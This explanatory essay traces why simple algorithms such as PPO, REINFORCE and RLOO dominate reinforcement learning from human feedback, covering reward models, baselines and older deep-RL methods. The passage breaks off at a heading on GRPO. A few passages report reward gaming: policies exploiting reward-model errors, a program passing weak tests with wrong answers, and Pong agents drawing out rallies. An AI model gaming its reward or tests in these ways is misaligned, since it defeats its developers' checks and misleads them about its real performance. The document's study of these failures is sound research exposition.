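# Why simple policy-optimisation algorithms dominate reinforcement learning from human feedback in published large-model training

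## How human preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a measure learned from human preferences. It suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful reply or a faithful summary. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. A pretrained model only continues the text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the name George W. Bush, then continued with calendar facts and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, gave the name and the dates in office, then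 stopped.

In the last step of RLHF, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities towards the answers that rated well. The algorithms that laboratories have published for this step, chiefly PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO, are simpler than much of what reinforcement-learning researchers favoured around 2016. Any explanation has to start with what these algorithms take as input and what they compute from it.

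### The three stages

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, training it to continue text in a given style and to summarise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe that later work treats as standard. It is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

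The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next comes the reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to give an output a score. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the comparisons mount up quickly. The reward model starts as a copy of a supervised model, with the layer that produces token probabilities replaced by one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training minimises

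$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Behind the formula lies the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the gap between two hidden scores. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people compared short clips of behaviour instead of text, likens this to chess, where a gap in Elo points predicts who will win. Here a gap of 1 means that the reward model expects a labeller to prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A gap of 3 means 95%.

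The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The data are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Asking for numerical scores instead would probably not have helped, because Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggled to give them consistently and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks.

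In the third stage the human labels stop. OpenAI took 31,000 further prompts, had the fine-tuned model answer them, scored the answers with the reward model, and updated the model with PPO. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model in training the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ given the model's parameters $\theta$. One complete answer sampled from it is a rollout. The core objective is

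$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \,\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. If an answer is 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its penalty is about $\beta$.

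According to Ziegler and colleagues, this KL penalty keeps some variety in the outputs, keeps the text coherent and on topic, and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. OpenAI tested the last effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by training a series of policies with different values of $\beta$. A little optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. With more optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

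### From a score to an update

Write $R(x,y)$ for the whole bracket above, the score minus the KL cost, and call it the reward. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average reward over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, R(x,y)$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. The way round this is an identity from school calculus, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, known here as the log-derivative trick. Treating $R$ as a fixed number for the moment:

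$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y|x)\, R = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy itself generates, so a modest sample gives an estimate. Each sampled answer contributes the direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its reward. This is the policy gradient, and Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built the REINFORCE family of algorithms on it. The formula uses $R$ only as a number, so a reward model, a person or a piece of software could supply it.

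The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. The usual remedy is a baseline: a reference score $b$ subtracted from the reward, so that the update uses $R - b$. The subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

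The argument has one condition. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer; otherwise $b$ cannot come out of the sum. The difference $R - b$ is an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an output did than the baseline. (The same identity ties up a loose end in the derivation. $R$ does contain $\theta$, through the KL term, but the extra piece this adds to the gradient is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero.)

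To see how much the noise can change, suppose the policy has only two possible answers to a prompt, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 11, and gives each half the time. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of B, $\pi(B) = \sigma(\theta)$, so $\nabla \log \pi$ is $+0.5$ for B and $-0.5$ for A. In the table, a positive update makes B more likely.

| Baseline | Update after sampling A | Update after sampling B | Average update |
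| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −5 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| 10.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.25 |
| 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever answer the policy sampled. Sampling A raises A's probability almost as much as sampling B raises B's, so the preference for B appears only as a small difference between two large opposing updates. The standard deviation of a single update is 21 times its mean, so it takes 441 samples to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the signal. With a baseline of 10.5, A has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely, B has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more likely, and every sample gives exactly the right step.

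Williams described this case in general form. With rewards that are always positive and no baseline, a two-output learner follows a random walk that leans towards the better output but may settle on the worse one. Any baseline between the two rewards makes it move towards the better output every time. A baseline matters even more with reward models because their zero point is arbitrary, so without a baseline the noise in training would depend on a constant that carries no information.

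Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recount Dayan's result that, with two possible outputs, the baseline with the least noise weights each reward by the probability of the other output. If A earns 10, B earns 11 and the policy gives B nine times in ten, this baseline is 10.1, while the average reward is 10.9. In practice the gain seems to be minor. Williams judged that Dayan's simulations showed only a slight improvement over the average, and Weaver and Tao proved that in long-running tasks the average becomes the best constant baseline as distant rewards come to count as much as near ones.

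### Tokens or whole answers

The derivation treated an answer as a single object, but a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \,|\, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. That leaves two ways to describe the problem.

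The first is the classical one, a sequence of decisions called a Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$; a learned version, also called a critic, predicts the final reward from a partial answer. The advantage of a token is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after choosing token $a$ in state $s$. Textbook versions shrink later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Lambert notes that nearly all RLHF code sets $\gamma$ to 1, because the score applies to the complete response and discounting would give earlier tokens a smaller share of the reward for no good reason. He expects discounting may become relevant again for agents that take separate steps, such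 as running code or searching the web.

The second description treats the whole answer as one action. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine: one pull, one payout.

| | Token by token | Whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Prompt and text so far | Prompt |
| Action | Next token | Complete answer |
| Reward | KL cost at each token, score at the last | One number |
| Baseline | Can change as the text unfolds | One per answer |
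| Advantage | Can differ between tokens | Same for every token |

If every token carries the full reward, the two descriptions yield the same gradient, since $R$ times the sum of the token gradients is $R$ times the gradient of the whole answer. They differ once the baseline varies along the text. For example, a solution to a mathematics problem might go well for 200 tokens and then drop a minus sign. Under the whole-answer description, all the tokens receive the same negative advantage, including the 200 good ones. An accurate critic would predict a high reward up to the slip and a low one after it, which would attribute the low reward to the slip. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens or steps raised or lowered the reward. Williams observed that REINFORCE with a single reward at the end spreads credit evenly over all the steps, and reported that this was especially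 slow in simulation. However, a critic is usually another large network to train, and its predictions may be wrong.

Published work mixes the whole-answer and token-by-token descriptions of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls its set-up a bandit environment, which treats the whole answer as one action, but InstructGPT's training applied a KL penalty to each token and used a value function. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that the whole-answer view is enough for RLHF.

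### Human-feedback rewards and verifiable rewards

Some tasks need no model of human preferences, because a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented family of models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for training on such checks. The objective is the one given above, with $r(x,y)$ replaced by a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training still used PPO and the KL penalty. The roughly 30,000 training prompts covered school and competition mathematics, as well as instructions with constraints that software can verify. This training raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been tuned on preferences, from 84.3% to 87.6% on a school mathematics benchmark and from 42.0% to 43.7% on a competition one.

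Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* that the same algorithms are used with both kinds of reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) likewise describes verifiable-reward training as PPO or GRPO run against a checker, without the reward-model stage. Findings about one kind of reward do not necessarily carry over to the other.

Reward models and checkers differ most plainly in how far a high reward can be trusted. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a stronger optimiser may simply find its mistakes sooner. With a sound checker, higher reward mostly reflects more correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one remaining failure, in which an incorrect answer passes the check, as when a program exploits weak tests. There seems to be another, which is that training can weaken skills the check doesn't measure. In the *Tulu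 3* experiments, the checks measured only a few skills, and the policy's average across all evaluations typically fell as it moved further from its starting point. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of reward is large enough to change how people train. Lambert calls the KL penalty critical when the score comes from a reward model, and reports that teams using verifiable rewards often weaken or remove it.

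A reward model can give two answers slightly different scores, whereas a check gives either full reward or none. Lambert notes that such sparse rewards make the returns more variable. A baseline or critic that adds little when training with a reward model might be worth using when training with checks.

An experiment in which per-token credit made no difference to short summaries is weak evidence about much longer outputs. The reinforcement learning in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* aimed at summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. According to Lambert, reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more before their output is checked.

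## What reinforcement-learning researchers favoured around 2016

In the mid-2010s, deep reinforcement learning was mostly applied to video games, simulated robots and board games. The neural network usually started from random weights, so it acted at random at first, and it learned only from a score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) explained why this is harder than learning from labelled examples. Rewards are often sparse and can arrive thousands of steps after the actions that led to them. Successive states of a game are highly correlated, while most deep-learning algorithms assume independent samples. The agent's own play also produces the data, so the data change whenever its behaviour does. The best-known methods of the period are easiest to understand as responses to one or two of these difficulties.

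### Deep Q-networks

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate policy. The network estimates $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best action at every later step. To act, the program picks the action with the highest estimate. Training relies on the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

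where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. An action is worth what it earns now plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. The unknown $Q^*$ stands on both sides, so DQN puts its own estimate on the right and adjusts the left to match:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \Big)^2\right]$$

Training with this loss spreads the value of a delayed reward backwards one state at a time, starting with the state just before the reward.

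Training a network on its own predictions can easily become unstable, so DQN has two safeguards. The replay buffer stores the last million frames of play, and each update uses a random batch from it. This breaks up the correlation between neighbouring frames and allows each experience to be used in many updates. The target network, with parameters $\theta^-$, is a copy of the Q-network that stays fixed between occasional refreshes, so that an update doesn't immediately change its own target. The 2013 version of DQN, which had no target network, beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games. DeepMind added the target network in the 2015 version, which performed comparably to a professional games tester across 49 games.

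Exploration remained crude. DQN acted entirely at random at first, and still took a random action one time in ten after the first million frames. Random exploration fails in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it almost never reaches a reward. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) addressed this by starting training episodes from points that human players had reached, and improved substantially on earlier learning methods.

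Other researchers refined existing methods. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), for example, sampled the more informative experiences in the buffer more often instead of sampling uniformly, which improved results on 41 of 49 games.

### Bootstrapping and A3C

DQN's target contains one observed reward and one prediction. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this bootstrapping: a prediction stands in for the part of the return that the program has not yet observed. How much to observe and how much to predict is a matter of choice. The advantage estimate with $n$ observed rewards is

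$$\hat{A}^{(n)}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

With a small $n$, the estimate has little noise but is affected by the critic's errors. If $n$ reaches the end of the episode, the estimate no longer uses the prediction $V(s_{t+n})$, so it is right on average but includes the noise of every later step.

Suppose 100 steps remain and each gives an independent random reward with a standard deviation of 1. Without discounting, the full return has a standard deviation of 10, while a one-step estimate has a standard deviation of only 1. But if the critic's value for the state an action leads to is 2 points too high, the one-step estimate for that action is also 2 points too high. Averaging 10,000 samples reduces the noise in the full return to 0.1 but leaves the 2-point error in the one-step estimate. Bootstrapping is therefore most attractive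 when samples are scarce and the critic is good. In RLHF, if we ignore the KL penalty, the only reward comes at the end, so any estimate that stops earlier consists entirely of the critic's predictions.

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used estimates of this kind in asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Sixteen threads on one ordinary processor each play their own copy of a game. Every few moves, a thread computes a policy gradient, with a critic as the baseline, and applies it to a shared network. The threads are usually in different parts of the game, so their updates are less correlated and A3C needs no replay buffer. A3C also adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, to make the policy less likely to settle too early on one action.

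After four days of training on 57 Atari games, the basic version of A3C averaged 497% of the human score. The strongest DQN variant in the comparison, with prioritised replay, averaged 464% after eight days on a graphics processor. A few games with very high scores raised these averages considerably, and the DQN variant had the higher median, 128% to 117%. By November, Babaeizadeh (2016) described A3C as the state of the art for various gaming tasks in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU*. A3C, a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, was therefore already a leading method in 2016, before anyone applied such a method to a large language model.

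### TRPO and its simplification, PPO

The gradient gives a direction but no safe distance. In supervised learning an overlong step does limited harm, because the next batch of data is as good as the last. In reinforcement learning, a policy that has just got worse also collects the next batch. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, addressed this with TRPO, which limits how far the policy's behaviour may move in each update:

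$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\, A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

The fraction is the importance ratio, an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio makes it possible to use samples from the old policy to estimate how well the new one would do. This constraint measures distance from the policy just before the update, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from a fixed reference model.

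Schulman and colleagues proved that an update can't reduce the expected return if it maximises an approximate objective minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence in any state. Here $C = 4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is $39{,}600\epsilon$, and a penalty that large would allow only tiny steps. The researchers therefore gave up the guarantee and constrained the average divergence to at most $\delta$, which they set to 0.01 in the robot experiments.

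Each TRPO update uses second-order information, which describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in different directions. The conjugate gradient method finds a step direction without storing the full matrix of these growth rates, and a line search then sets the step's length. In simulation, TRPO learned to make a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. A related method that replaced the constraint with a fixed-coefficient penalty never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. On Atari games, TRPO beat the earlier methods only in some cases.

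TRPO also had a variant called vine, which returns to states in the middle of an episode and tries several actions from each. This gives much better advantage estimates, but it requires a system that can return to an arbitrary state, which a physical robot can't do. Language models meet this requirement because their states are only text.

Schulman and other OpenAI researchers introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, two years later in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They considered TRPO relatively complicated, and it did not work with networks that share parameters between policy and value function, or with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO keeps the importance ratio but replaces the constraint and the second-order calculation with clipping, which limits the effect of a ratio far from 1, and uses ordinary gradient descent.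 The researchers tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, so they had reasons other than RLHF for simplifying the algorithm that later became standard there.

### Reusing experience in continuous control

A3C and TRPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from the current policy's samples and then discard them. This is wasteful for a robot, which gathers experience in real time. DQN reuses old experience, but it has to find the action with the highest value, which is awkward when an action is a set of continuous joint torques. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues considered an arm with seven joints and only three settings for each in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). This gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ actions, and they judged that training a DQN-like network on so many was "likely intractable" because such a large set is hard to explore.

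Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains two networks. The actor outputs an action directly, and the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Because the critic is differentiable, training can use its gradient to adjust the actor towards actions with higher estimated value. DDPG keeps the replay buffer and target networks of the deep Q-network (DQN). It solved nearly all of its test tasks within 2.5 million steps of experience, a twentieth of what DQN needed to play Atari games well.

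A vocabulary of tokens doesn't suit this method in its original form. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than 2,187 actions, and a token such as "cat" can't be adjusted slightly the way a torque can. Computing the maximum over the vocabulary is easy, since a language model already produces a number for every token. Lillicrap and colleagues warned that large sets of actions are hard to explore, but a pretrained model explores very differently from a random one.

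DDPG was also fragile. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, called it brittle and sensitive to its settings, and proposed an off-policy method that rewards randomness as well as success:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The entropy term keeps the policy exploring and makes it spread probability across actions that look equally good. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that their method outperformed earlier on-policy and off-policy methods on a range of continuous control tasks, with very similar results across random seeds.

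Soft actor-critic's objective is closely related to the one used in RLHF. With a finite set of actions, an entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty towards a policy that picks every action with equal probability. RLHF replaces that uniform policy with the fine-tuned language model, so its penalty pulls towards plausible text rather than random behaviour.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

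*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo. A policy network first learned to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions. DeepMind then used REINFORCE to improve a copy of this network, which played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a position. The system, which contained no deep Q-network, used Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations during a match, with the policy network suggesting moves and the value network helping to judge the resulting positions.

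AlphaGo's policy training closely resembles the recipe for language models. Both first imitate people, then apply a simple policy gradient to one final score. AlphaGo's score was the actual result of the game, which makes it closer to a verifiable reward than to a reward model's estimate. REINFORCE produced a stronger network than imitation did, but the search used the imitation network to suggest moves because it worked better for that purpose. The REINFORCE network mattered mainly because its games supplied the training data for the value network.

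AlphaZero did without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained one network with two outputs, move probabilities $p$ and an expected result $v$. The program plays against itself and runs a tree search before every move. The search returns its own distribution over moves, $\pi_{\text{search}}$, based on how often it visited each one. After the game, training minimises

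$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi_{\text{search}}^{\top} \log p$$

plus a small penalty on large weights, where $z$ is the final result. The first term teaches the network to predict who wins. The second moves its probabilities towards the search's choices, which are usually better than its own first guesses. This gets round much of the credit-assignment problem, because every position supplies a detailed target even though the game yields only one result. It also copes with a random start, since the search can improve on a weak network and the improved network then guides a better search.

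AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. Training used a lot of hardware, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games and 64 newer ones training the networks. The method also relied on exact knowledge of the rules, because the search has to work out the position that follows each move.

Language generation meets that last requirement because, as Lambert notes, its transitions are deterministic. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. But AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, which is not feasible with a network the size of a large language model on similar hardware. Search is also a strong optimiser, which makes a reward model's mistakes a bigger problem.

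### The first deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

Most of these methods were available by 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They trained Atari players with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, and simulated robots with TRPO. They collected human comparisons during training, so the reward model kept changing, and they chose policy gradients because they wanted algorithms that could tolerate this. A method like DQN would have been at a disadvantage because its Q-values describe returns under the old reward and have to be relearned whenever the reward model changes.

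That reason applies less well to InstructGPT's third stage, where the reward model stayed fixed. Christiano and colleagues had also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start, which worked badly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced extremely long rallies. The algorithm could not make up for a reward model that had never been trained on the behaviour it was scoring.

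### Simple methods that kept up

Even on games and robots, the case for elaborate algorithms was weaker than it looked. Salimans and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, discarded the value function and ignored individual actions altogether. Their method adds random noise to the network's parameters, plays whole episodes with each altered copy, and moves the parameters towards the alterations that scored well:

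$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $F$ is the total reward of an episode, each $\varepsilon_i$ is a random vector and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. It follows from the same log-derivative trick as REINFORCE, applied to random parameters instead of random actions. Delayed rewards cause it no special trouble, because it only ever looks at the total.

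With 1,440 processor cores, the method trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. It did better than A3C on 23 Atari games and worse on 28. It needed three to ten times as much data as A3C, but the computation was so easy to split across machines that training took only an hour.

Mania and colleagues (2018) went further in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They used linear policies, with no hidden layers, and a random search with a few adjustments, such as rescaling the inputs and keeping only the best search directions. Their approach matched the sample efficiency of the leading methods on the standard simulated walking and running tasks, and took at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them.

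These results contrast with the TRPO experiments, in which two older gradient-free methods did poorly on the larger problems. Schulman and colleagues had attributed this to the number of parameters, since such methods need more samples as that number grows. Salimans and colleagues showed that using enough processors made it practical to collect the extra samples, at least for networks of that period. Random search also showed that a linear policy can make a simulated robot run, so good performance on that task is poor evidence that an algorithm's complicated parts are necessary. Researchers in 2018 therefore already had reason to doubt that more elaborate algorithms were generally better, although these results don't show that random search would work for a model with billions of parameters.

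### How the assumptions fit language models

The table compares what each method relies on with the conditions of language-model training: an action for each token in the vocabulary, known transitions, usually a single score at the end, and samples that require computation but no robot time.

| Method | What it relies on | Does language-model training provide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | A small set of actions; old experience that stays useful | Tens of thousands of actions at each step. Old answers are reusable, but with one final score most updates rest on predictions alone |
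| A3C | Many cheap copies of the environment | Mostly. One prompt can start any number of answers, but a large model has to write them |
| TRPO | Second-order calculations at every update | Possible, but each calculation handles vectors as long as the model's list of parameters |
| PPO | Fresh samples; ordinary gradient steps | Yes, at the price of generating new answers for each batch |
| DDPG and soft actor-critic | Continuous actions; samples costly enough to justify reuse | Tokens are discrete. Long answers are costly, so reuse still has some appeal |
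| AlphaZero | Known transitions; many network evaluations per move; a trustworthy result | Transitions are known exactly. Evaluations are expensive, and only a sound check gives a trustworthy result |
| Evolution strategies and random search | A total score per episode; very many cheap episodes | One score is enough. Episodes are expensive, and the number of parameters is far larger than in the original tests |

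## The algorithms used on language models, from PPO to GRPO and after

PPO was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language models with all its components intact. Most later algorithms either remove one of those components or fix a fault in an earlier algorithm. For example, a policy might write four answers to one prompt that score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, with an average of 0.5. Every algorithm below uses scores like these to raise or lower the probability of each token. According to Lambert, the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep the update from going too far.

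### PPO: reuse with a limit

The plain policy gradient uses a batch of answers for one update and then discards it. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, so PPO weights each token by the importance ratio

$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t|s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before that token, and maximises, for each token,

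$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar{\rho}_t A_t\big)$$

Here $\bar{\rho}_t$ is the clipped ratio. The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and otherwise moves it to the nearer limit. $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

A token with a positive advantage starts with a ratio of exactly 1, and the first steps raise it. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the clipped term is constant and its gradient is zero, so the token stops contributing to the remaining steps on that batch. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing in the same way once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum matters when a ratio has moved in the wrong direction. If updates to other tokens have lowered a positive-advantage token's ratio to 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still raises the token's probability. Clipping therefore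 removes the incentive to move a ratio further in the right direction, but updates to other tokens can still move it past the limit.

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, worse than acting at random. Clipping at 0.2 gave 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping gave 0.74. Those policies started from random weights and took many gradient steps per batch, whereas Lambert puts common practice in language-model training at one to four. With a single step per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect.

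### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO still needs a value for $A_t$, and it gets one from a critic. The previous section described estimates that observe $n$ rewards and predict the rest. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, avoided choosing a single $n$ by averaging over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. The average reduces to a short formula:

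$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's forecast over one step, plus any reward received at that step. Suppose the answer that scored 0.9 had only three tokens, and the critic predicted 0.5 before the first, 0.6 after the first and 0.8 after the second. With no discounting and no KL penalty, the $\delta_t$ values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the advantages are as follows.

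| $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

At $\lambda = 0$, a token is credited only with the change it caused in the critic's forecast. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and each token is credited with the final 0.9 minus the forecast made just before it. The critic is then only a baseline, so the estimate is right on average even when the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues considered bias (error that more samples don't remove) worse than noise, but they accepted a little bias for much less noise.

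Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that value, a change in forecast 100 tokens ahead enters the sum with weight $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the final score therefore has almost no direct effect on the training signal for the early tokens, which depends instead on the critic's forecasts for the text soon after them.

Training a critic adds a second loss, the squared error between its predictions and the returns, and a coefficient to balance that loss against the policy loss. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory when PPO is used to train from human feedback: the policy, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and the critic. PPO trains the policy and the critic, and uses the other two only to compute probabilities and scores.

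### REINFORCE and RLOO: no critic

REINFORCE, in the version that Ahmadian and colleagues use, has no critic and no importance ratio. It treats the whole answer as one action, makes one update, and subtracts the running average of all rewards so far:

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

A running average takes almost no compute, but it is the same for every prompt. If training has averaged 0.3 so far, the answers that scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 all have positive advantages, even though 0.4 is below average for this prompt. On a harder prompt, all four answers might have negative advantages. These errors cancel over many prompts but add noise in the meantime.

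REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes that noise by sampling $k$ answers to each prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average score of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The answer that scored 0.9 has an advantage of 0.53, because the other answers average 0.37. The answer that scored 0.5 equals the average of the others, so its advantage is 0. The remaining two get −0.13 and −0.40. This baseline replaces the critic's estimate at the start of the answer. It needs no training because it is computed from fresh samples at every step, but sampling takes longer.

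An answer's own score is left out of its baseline because a baseline may not depend on the answer it is used to judge. Including the score here would make the average update smaller but leave its direction unchanged. If the baseline were the average of all four scores, the advantages would be 0.40, 0, −0.10 and −0.30, each three-quarters of the RLOO value.

Under RLOO, every token of the best answer gets the same 0.53, whereas the critic in the three-token example gave each token its own number.

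### GRPO: PPO's ratio with a group baseline

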